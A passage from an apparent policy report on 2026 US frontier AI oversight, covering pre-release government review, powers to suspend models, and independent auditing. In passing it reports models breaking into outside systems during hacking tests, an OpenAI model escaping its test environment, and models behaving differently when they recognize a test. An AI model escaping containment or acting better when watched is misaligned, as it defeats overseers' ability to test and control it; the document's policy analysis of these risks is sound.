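
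The review is formally voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the government has restricted particular models by other means. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable, the public version of its Mythos model, because it feared foreign adversaries would use it to attack American companies. It also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, SiliconANGLE reports. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills.

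A developer that refused a review would have to consider whether its next model might be treated the same way. Observers have disagreed about how to describe this arrangement. In September, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping to self-regulation. In December, Hashim and colleagues treated approval before release as the administration's existing approach. The law supports Duball's description, but the government has treated Anthropic and OpenAI more as Hashim and colleagues describe.

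Critics of licensing tend to overlook a drawback of informal pressure for developers. Under the 2026 arrangement, a company could face a demand to delay a model without knowing what standard the model had failed to meet. A licensing statute could give developers published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

### What testing can find

SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. A government test could reveal such a skill in a model whose developer had missed it or played it down. Suppose a government institute tests two of Corvane's models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or models can practice attacks. The range imitates a company's network, and the institute has hardened it against attack and has not planted a way in.

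In this invented test, Corvane's older model fails all ten runs. Its new model breaks in without human help in nine of ten, at $200 a run.

The institute now has evidence about the new model that does not depend on Corvane's own tests. If Corvane had rated the model's hacking skills as low, the institute, which has no product to sell, would question that rating.

How well a test result predicts real attacks depends on the test's conditions. If the institute tests with safeguards off, the model may give help that an ordinary customer would not get. If nobody defends the network, the test leaves out a security team that might notice the intrusion and stop it. Nine successes by the later model after none by the earlier one would be good evidence of a large jump in capability, but weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a well-defended company.

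At $200 per run, a government could run an evaluation 100 times for $20,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Khan also considers running evaluations comparatively cheap. The expensive part is paying people to build a realistic network and interpret the results.

### A 60-day review and a two-month release cycle

Of the objections to pre-release review, delay affects developers most directly. Suppose Corvane finishes a new model every two months, and the law requires a 60-day review that begins when training ends.

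| Model | Training ends | Review ends and sale begins | Next model replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 1 | April 30 | June 30 |
| B | May 1 | June 30 | August 30 |
| C | July 1 | August 30 | October 31 |

Corvane still releases a model every two months, but each one reaches customers about 60 days later than it otherwise could, roughly a day before the company finishes the next. If a new model raises Corvane's annual revenue of $8 billion by 10 percent, a 60-day wait costs the company about $130 million. Users also wait for the model's benefits, including help in finding security flaws before criminals do.

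The actual delay should be shorter, because Corvane would have tested the model anyway. If its own tests take 30 days and government testers work alongside its staff, the review adds only 30 more days. Testers can also start on an unfinished version and then check whether the final one differs. Early release to trusted partners would let hospitals or power companies repair their software while the review continues.

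Many releases are updates to existing models. If two of Corvane's six releases each year needed the full 60-day review and the other four were minor updates that needed a ten-day check, the total would be 160 review days instead of 360. Fixes that only strengthen a safeguard should not have to wait, because the delay would leave the weaker version in use.

But the timetable leaves the reviewer no slack. If one team reviews all of Corvane's models and each review takes 75 days, the review of model B starts 15 days late, and the delay grows by another 15 days with each model. The sixth model would be released 150 days after its training ended.

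### Whether an agency could keep up

Five developers on Corvane's schedule would submit 30 models a year. A team that takes 60 days per model can review six a year, so the agency would need five teams. With only three teams, it could finish 18 reviews. The other 12 models could go on sale without a completed government review under OpenAI's deadline rule, but would have to wait under a licensing rule, and the backlog would grow the next year.

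Khan criticizes the automatic release because it would make the review requirement weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. A single 30-day extension would give the agency more time to finish, and Corvane would know that no review could last more than 90 days. Legislators could also see how many extensions the agency used and judge its budget accordingly. An extension would not help an agency that is permanently short of staff, so the law would still need a rule for what happens on day 91.

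Hiring is probably a tighter limit than money. Khan reads the Great American AI Act draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. If each of the five teams had 15 specialists, at a full cost of $500,000 per person, staff would cost $37.5 million a year. Finding those 75 people would be harder, since the companies they would be testing pay more. Khan notes that faster hiring rules do not close the pay gap and that many recruits would have to come from the developers. The agency would need conflict-of-interest rules for people who move between it and the developers.

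An agency can also fail by taking on too much at once. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would test models, set standards, certify outside assessors, coordinate with other agencies and invent ways to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan worries more about CAISI starting all these tasks at once than about the total amount of work. In its first year, CAISI might sensibly run only hacking and biology tests on the few most capable models.

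A drafter could also divide the testing by expertise. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed testing by both government and third parties. One of her committee's aides suggested that national security experts could test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government testers would then focus on questions that require classified knowledge.

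### Favoritism

A body that can delay a product can also favor some companies over others, and the 2026 arrangement gave critics two examples. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent when big companies previewed the August framework, and a coalition from the left and right demanded that the framework be published. A company that has read the rules can design its next model around them months before a rival learns what they are.

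The executive order also lets officials and developers choose the trusted partners that get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that there are no public criteria for choosing them. Early access is worth money because a bank that can spend 30 days using a powerful new model to look for flaws in its own software will be safer on release day than a competitor that could not.

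The Federation also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. It also proposes that the government publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each one does. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

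Officials have a fair reason to keep test questions secret, because publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and could show attackers what to look for. That reason does not cover the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for a decision. A law could require officials to publish these and let a developer appeal to a judge who is cleared to see the secret material.

### Foreign competitors

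Concern that review would slow American companies but not foreign ones stopped the May draft. If an American developer is three months ahead of a foreign rival, a 60-day delay uses up two thirds of its lead in the market. The delay has less effect on competition between American companies, because they must all wait.

A review law can reduce this disadvantage by covering every model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based. Foreign customers could still choose the rival during the review. The delay affects sales more than research. Corvane can train model B while testers examine model A, so it can keep its technical lead unless the law also restricts internal work.

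Open models are harder to regulate. The White House plan to exempt lower-cost ones would spare small developers an expense that might drive them out of the market, but it would also exempt releases that nobody can reverse, since users keep the weights they have downloaded. Cost is also a poor measure of danger because the price of a given capability keeps falling. Cantwell's proposed standards would cover open-source models, and a short capability test before publication would burden developers less than a full review.

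### Predicting what happens after release

Even a careful review tests a model under conditions that will soon differ from public use. Customers connect models to new tools, combine them with other models and share tricks for getting past filters. A skilled attacker may work on one target for months, while testers have weeks to cover dozens of tasks. Tests can also overstate a model's danger, for example by using a simulated network without defenders.

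The review before release is best treated as the first of several. Cantwell's framework calls for continuous testing and reports of serious failures. If Corvane's filter worked in April but users found a way around it in June, testers could repeat the pathogen sessions using that method and see whether the model still met the company's rule. Testing with safeguards off is also useful because it shows the harm that could follow if every filter failed.

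Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior during a test is weaker evidence than a dangerous skill the model displays.

### Harm before release

A review tied to release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs earlier, such as during testing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its newest models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during the company's own hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding they did have access, SiliconANGLE reports.

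Developers also use their models to write code and run experiments, which may give the models access to valuable systems, including the weights of other models. The longer a release review lasts, the longer a company may use its newest model internally before an outsider has examined it. In the timetable above, Corvane's staff could use model B for all of May and June while the public had only model A.

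MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticizes that bill for requiring no disclosure before training begins or before internal use. SB 53 does somewhat better because it requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use for California's emergency services office every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. With three months between summaries, a developer that finishes a new model every two months could start using one internally and finish its successor before the next summary was due.

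Other proposals go further. OpenAI's framework would have outside assessors periodically examine highly capable internal deployments. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Of the three leading federal bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring government tests before internal use.

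Developers can object that internal use has no clear starting date. Engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and a 60-day wait before each trial would stop the work. A law could instead base the review requirement on what the company lets the model do. Staff could question a new model on an isolated computer without a review, but the company would have to complete a capability test before giving the model internet access, control over other systems or a part in training its successor. The company's own testers could run that test before the model is finished. The law would also have to cover the tests themselves, by requiring an independent check that a supposedly isolated network is isolated.

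## The power to block a release or suspend a model

Under a stop power, a developer may release its model unless the government steps in, whereas a licensing law requires approval first. The drafter has to decide who can order a stop, what they must show first, how long the order lasts and where the developer can appeal.

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act covers these questions in the most detail. The June discussion draft had no equivalent. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto.

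### How an order works under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power applies to every frontier developer, including one like Tessaly with no revenue. The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto the order.

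The text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows an order to restrict a model without shutting it down entirely. The order can limit particular users, purposes or means of access, and it can impose limits that apply only while a safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could bar Corvane's model from answering the general public's biology questions while hospitals continue to use it.

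Partial limits on access work only if the developer can enforce them. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, the government imposed export controls that restricted access to Anthropic's models only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government lifted the controls later that month.

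Every restriction under Section 8 begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip both if the risk leaves no time, but must explain why in writing. If Corvane received an order on September 1, the longest timetable before any renewal would be as follows.

| Date | Step |
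|---|---|
| September 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| September 11 | Last day for Corvane to request a hearing |
| October 11 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Corvane asked on September 11 |
| October 15 | Last full day of the provisional order, and the last chance to replace it with a final one |
| January 13 | A final order issued on October 15 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

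At the hearing, the Secretary must give Corvane all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Act does not define "adequate evidence". The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer.

The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The order must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

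By January 13, Corvane's model would have been off the market for 134 days. If the model would have added $800 million a year to revenue, as in the earlier example, Corvane would have lost about $290 million. It would also have finished two newer models by then. By default, the suspension order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so Corvane could not avoid the suspension by distilling the old model into a new one.

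Corvane could challenge an order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., once it was final. The court must set a schedule within ten days. It can overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Under this standard, the court gives considerable weight to the Secretary's judgment of the evidence. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it, and a developer that defies it faces daily fines.

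The Secretary must know about internal use to stop it. An IVO can inspect a very large developer's records at any time, but smaller frontier developers have no IVO, so the emergency power covers many companies that no IVO inspects. The Secretary also has no duty to act on an IVO's referral.

### What "imminent" means

The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so the definitions do not clearly require the disaster itself to be close.

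A Secretary could therefore argue that a model that helps novices make pathogens poses a present risk from its first day on sale, even if an attacker would need a year to use that help. Corvane would answer that this reading gives the word "imminent" almost no effect. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so the Secretary could not count on winning.

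The definitions also set no probability threshold, so two reasonable officials could disagree on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is "material". A drafter could settle much of this disagreement by stating whether the government can act on a proven dangerous capability with failing safeguards, or also needs evidence that someone is about to use that capability.

### Corrective orders

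Under the July text, a developer has 14 days to respond to the repairs an IVO recommends. If the developer's plan is poor, the IVO can issue an unfavorable opinion but cannot force the developer to make the repairs. The government's strongest response is an emergency order, which it can issue only when the danger is imminent.

Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which direct a developer to fix a problem. These suit cases like Corvane's faulty filter, where the danger has a known remedy and a complete suspension may be excessive. They would be most useful if they had a lower standard of proof than emergency orders. If officials still had to show that the danger was imminent, they could issue an emergency order and make the repair a condition for lifting it.

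### The Lieu bill and the Senate draft

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, days after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

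The bill would also require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. Without one, a developer might be unable to carry out an order to suspend a model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that has escaped human control.

Homeland Security's experience with cyberattacks makes it a natural choice to handle a runaway model. It is less obviously suited to judging whether a model under human control gives too much help with biology. Leaving the definitions to CISA would let the rules change as models change, but companies would not know how broad the power was until the agency had written those definitions.

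In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

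A duty of care governs the developer's choices throughout design, while a blocking power applies to the finished model. A breach of the duty could matter even if the model never reaches customers. A careful developer could still build a model too dangerous to release, so the duty does not remove the need for a blocking power.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would allow a block only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

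The biggest difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a federal court would decide whether to impose a block. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court, which would rule on every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would cause the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

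TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and represented the framework the company had promoted since June. That framework had already asked for judicial safeguards on coverage decisions. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". That experience may give Anthropic a selfish reason to want a judge involved, but the company may still be right that officials need a check.

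Much of the public criticism concerned the casualty threshold. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology companies would dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replies that setting a threshold for one government power does not make smaller harms acceptable, but he questions whether a regulated company should write the first draft of the test.

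California's law and the FRONTIER Act use similar numbers, but the numbers matter more in Anthropic's draft because it would prohibit any other federal agency from suspending a model. If that prohibition applied regardless of the reason for the suspension, no federal agency could suspend a model that threatened 40 lives. The FRONTIER Act also makes its procedure exclusive, but only for federal action based on imminent catastrophic risk, so agencies could still use their other powers against smaller dangers.

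Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. A judge who had just heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe would probably consider the harm from not blocking the model anyway, but one added sentence would remove the imbalance.

The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin objects that this would make an order harder to get than under existing law, and this objection is more difficult to answer than his other one. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on containment failures and on the risks of automated AI research.

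### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Suppose Corvane plans to start selling another model in three weeks. With its safeguards on, the model gives outside testers useful help with a pathogen in nine of 20 sessions. It has never escaped Corvane's control, and the government knows of no one planning an attack.

| Proposal | Who decides | Main test | Order against Corvane? |
|---|---|---|---|
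| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce, then a court on appeal | Imminent catastrophic risk | Possible, with a dispute over "imminent" |
| Lieu bill | Homeland Security | An emergency such as loss of control | Unlikely, unless CISA's rules cover dangerous test results |
| Senate draft | The government, then a court on appeal | The model is unsafe | Probably, if the final text requires no imminence |
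| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Unlikely |

A corrective order would suit this case, because Corvane could repair the filter before the sale. If the law required approval before release, officials could just withhold it.

Now suppose intelligence officers find a group with laboratory equipment waiting for the model to go on sale. The FRONTIER Act would clearly allow an order, and Commerce would have a strong case under Anthropic's draft, even though Corvane's model and its test results have not changed. A strict imminence test therefore depends heavily on what the government knows about attackers, which it cannot learn from model testers.

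### Waiting for imminence or acting on a forecast

The argument for requiring that harm be imminent is that forecasts of AI harm are uncertain, and someone could forecast serious harm from almost any capable model. If an official could block or suspend a model based on a forecast alone, developers would have little protection against overly cautious decisions, and patients, businesses and security teams could lose useful tools for months.

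The argument against it is that some harms come without usable warning. Someone could get advice from a model in October and spend the winter preparing an attack in private. Suspending the model once the attack was visibly imminent would not remove the advice they already had.

Suppose Corvane needs 45 days to repair its filter and can sell the model in the meantime or wait. Waiting would cost it about $100 million in revenue. If the faulty filter creates a one-in-200 chance per year of an attack that kills 20,000 people, selling during those 45 days would cause about 12 expected deaths. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the benefit of waiting would be over $120 million. If the chance were one in 2,000, the benefit would be about $12 million.

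Lost revenue roughly approximates what users would lose, but the decision depends mainly on the chance of an attack, which Corvane's tests do not measure.

A sensible compromise is to require less proof for shorter and narrower orders. For example, officials could restrict a model's answers about biology for 45 days because of bad test results, but would need evidence of a more immediate threat to suspend the whole model or renew the order repeatedly. Section 8 already allows partial restrictions and a preliminary determination, but both require the threat to be imminent.

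### Political abuse

A Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure and could use the power to block or suspend models against a company that had angered the White House. The Secretary could also protect a favored company by ignoring warnings about its models.

Section 8 has some defenses against misuse. The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The exclusivity rule also binds the president. The government could not use export controls to get around Section 8 if an imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its reason, though it could still give a different reason.

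The weakest point is the first 45 days. Until a final order follows, courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order. A Secretary could suspend Corvane's model during a rival's product launch and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. The Act requires publication only of final orders, so the public might not see the Secretary's reasons either.

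Anthropic's draft prevents unreviewed orders by requiring a judge's approval first, but a dangerous model could stay on sale while the government prepared its case. In other emergencies, a federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days, and then hold a fuller hearing. A frontier AI law could similarly let the Secretary act at once but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it, so the government would not have six weeks of unreviewed power.

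### Whether a block restricts speech

A developer might also challenge an order under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security.

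The challenge would depend on how far a court treated releasing a model as speech. Publishing weights has the strongest claim to count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, holding that licensing rules for encryption source code were a prior restraint, partly because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Weights are also harder to describe as expression than source code, because nobody can read an argument in them. Selling access to a model looks more like providing a service, and a company that runs a model for its own research may have no audience.

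Even if a release is speech, a grave enough danger may justify stopping it. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required prompt review by a judge and put the burden of proof on the censor. If that rule applied to models, 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to defend. Section 8 allows court claims that the section itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could use such a claim to challenge a particular provisional order. Anthropic's draft would be safer on this point because a judge decides first.

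### Weights that nobody can recall

Corvane's customers use its model on servers the company controls, so Corvane could obey a suspension within minutes. Suppose Qelva's next model exceeds 10^26 operations and Qelva posts the weights online. By the time the Secretary acts a week later, 50,000 people have downloaded the weights.

Section 8 would bind Qelva, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That probably excludes a stranger who had already downloaded the file. Even if 99.9 percent of the downloaders deleted it, 50 copies would remain, and anyone who kept one could post it again or train the model further to remove its refusals. An order could still stop Qelva from distributing more copies, which would hinder casual users more than a determined attacker.

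The government therefore has to act before publication, when an imminent attack is hardest to show. The July text counts releasing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report, but the developer may publish that report on the same day as the weights. A drafter could instead require 30 days' notice before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights, and let officials extend the wait if tests showed a dangerous capability. A strict kill-switch rule would amount to a ban on releasing weights, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

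Developers of open models can object that a power to block releases would favor closed competitors. Published weights let outside researchers examine a model and let businesses use it without sending their data to another company. Blocking a release also achieves little if an equally capable model can already be downloaded.

The July text only partly reflects that last argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes frontier models. Qelva therefore could not qualify for that exclusion by citing a rival's published weights. It could still argue that its model's help with weapons was already publicly available, because another part of the definition covers such help only if it is not publicly available.

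## Choosing an independent evaluator and giving it access

An official deciding whether to block a model needs evidence from someone other than the company that built it. This outside work includes three jobs that need different skills: testing a model, checking whether the company follows its own safety framework, and judging whether that framework is good enough. People often call all three "auditing".

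### Testers, compliance auditors and assessors

Testers measure how often Corvane's model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. The company's own rule limits this to two sessions in ten. The testing team has to include biologists and people who are good at getting past filters.

A compliance auditor might never use the model. The auditor reads the test logs, finds out who approved the release and checks that Corvane counted the outside testers' sessions, as its rule requires.

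An assessor asks whether two in ten is a safe limit. The answer depends partly on estimates of likely attacks, which Corvane's tests cannot provide.

| | Testing | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Corvane | How often does the model help a novice? | Did Corvane apply its two-in-ten rule? | Is two in ten a safe limit? |
| Access | The model, with and without safeguards | Test logs, release decisions and staff | All of these, plus security and governance records |
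| Main skills | Biology, hacking, getting past filters | Auditing and reading technical records | Risk assessment in several fields |
| Rough time needed | Two to eight weeks per model | One to three months a year | Continuous |

A law that requires only the compliance audit leaves a gap. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

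An adequacy assessment closes that gap, but it can leave a judgment about public safety to a private firm. Two honest IVOs could disagree about Corvane's faulty filter if one put the chance of a deadly attack at one in 200 a year and the other at one in 2,000. In the earlier example, a 45-day wait for repairs was worthwhile only at the higher figure.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each justifies. They recommend Level 1, which matches best practice as of January 2026, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A Level 1 auditor could report that the version Corvane supplied gave dangerous help in four of ten sessions, but could not show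 that Corvane sells the same version or that its staff had handed over all of their own results.

Level 2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The auditor sees more non-public information than at Level 1, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. With release records and staff interviews, the auditor might learn that a manager had overruled Corvane's testers, or that engineers were already using a more dangerous model internally. A company could still fool the auditor by forging its logs well.

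Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. At these levels, auditors would examine the full range of a company's systems and processes and assume less. Only at Level 4 could they rule out deception serious enough to matter. For Corvane, that would include establishing that it had no undeclared model running on chips rented in another company's name. Even then, the auditors would know only that their evidence was genuine and complete, and predicting how often criminals would succeed with the model would be as hard as before.

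Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can cause harm without going on sale, for instance if someone steals its weights. They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. If Corvane replaced its filter in June, an April finding that depended on the old filter would no longer count.

Current practice falls well short of this. Most outside assessments rely on public information. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that evaluate models, so mandatory audits would bring their employers more work. But companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict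 terms, which supports the paper's claim that deeper access is practical.

### Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a compliance auditor to demonstrate competence but does not require a license. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any fee that depends on the result.

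An IVO needs a license from the new Under Secretary of Commerce. It must submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The independence requirement will be awkward to apply because each very large developer retains its own IVO and presumably pays it, so an IVO could get most of its income from that industry. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to address this in conflict-of-interest rules.

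The bill lets an IVO ask for any unredacted records, staff interviews or systems it reasonably needs, and the developer's confidentiality rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The compliance auditor also gets broad access, but the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. An IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so readers at least know what it could not check.

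The 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent risk to the Secretary of Commerce starts when the IVO determines that the risk is imminent, so an IVO that got an alarming test result a month ago but is still deciding has no deadline. A drafter could instead start the 72 hours at the test result. For less urgent problems, the IVO has seven days to report after concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a result.

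An IVO loses its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs. This gives IVOs a good reason to report the problems they find, but also a reason to recommend every repair they can think of, which could make the important ones easy to miss.

The duty to retain an IVO would take a long time to have any effect. If Congress reintroduced the July text and it became law on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO then got its license on December 1, Corvane would have until December 1, 2028 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029. On its two-month schedule, Corvane would release about 13 models between the law's enactment and that report. The duty would never begin if no suitable organization applied for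 a license.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the reports would cover the IVOs' independence from the industry and include recommendations to preserve it. On the same timetable, the first report would be due in March 2028, nine months before Corvane had to retain an IVO. The GAO could describe the license holders by then but would have few assessments to examine.

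Under the July text, the developer chooses its IVO from the licensed ones. Trahan's November revision would have the government assign evaluators instead, so a developer could no longer choose a lenient one.

### Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly compliance audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *SB 813* (2026), a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis that also covers other states' bills, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The lead auditor must sign a report describing the methods used, the company's internal controls, any material departures from the law's requirements and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, while the public gets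 a high-level summary.

SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed rulebooks that fit this description, but auditors of frontier AI have very little guidance of this kind. Two of them could examine the same company in quite different ways and both comply.

Several California AI bills proposed audit requirements that did not become law, including the outside audits required by an early draft of SB 53. Trade groups opposing one such measure wrote that the AI auditing system was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

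Governor Newsom signed two laws to fill that gap on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry must open by January 1, 2029, and from that date only auditors listed in it may conduct a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's hacking skills that no state law required would probably not count.

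Neither law requires any company to be audited. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

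The IVOs in SB 813 have a different role from the federal ones. In the July version of the bill, a seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and a higher, voluntary standard for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the higher standard. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance and every other field that uses AI.

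On December 7 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced a much stronger bill. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside each frontier developer spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Tessaly, the invented start-up with large spending and no revenue, would have lighter duties under SB 53 but would get an evaluator under AB 1. The bill would also require risk assessments before internal use and let the state's emergency services office suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text.

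An evaluator who works inside the company can notice that engineers have started using a new model before any report on it exists. The federal SAFE AI Act would use government staff for this. In September, several company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for embedding outside organizations. More than 100 researchers and evaluators responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a developer could not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator would have full editorial control, and each company would take in several organizations and let them say publicly where they disagreed. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside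 evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed under the name of its parent, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

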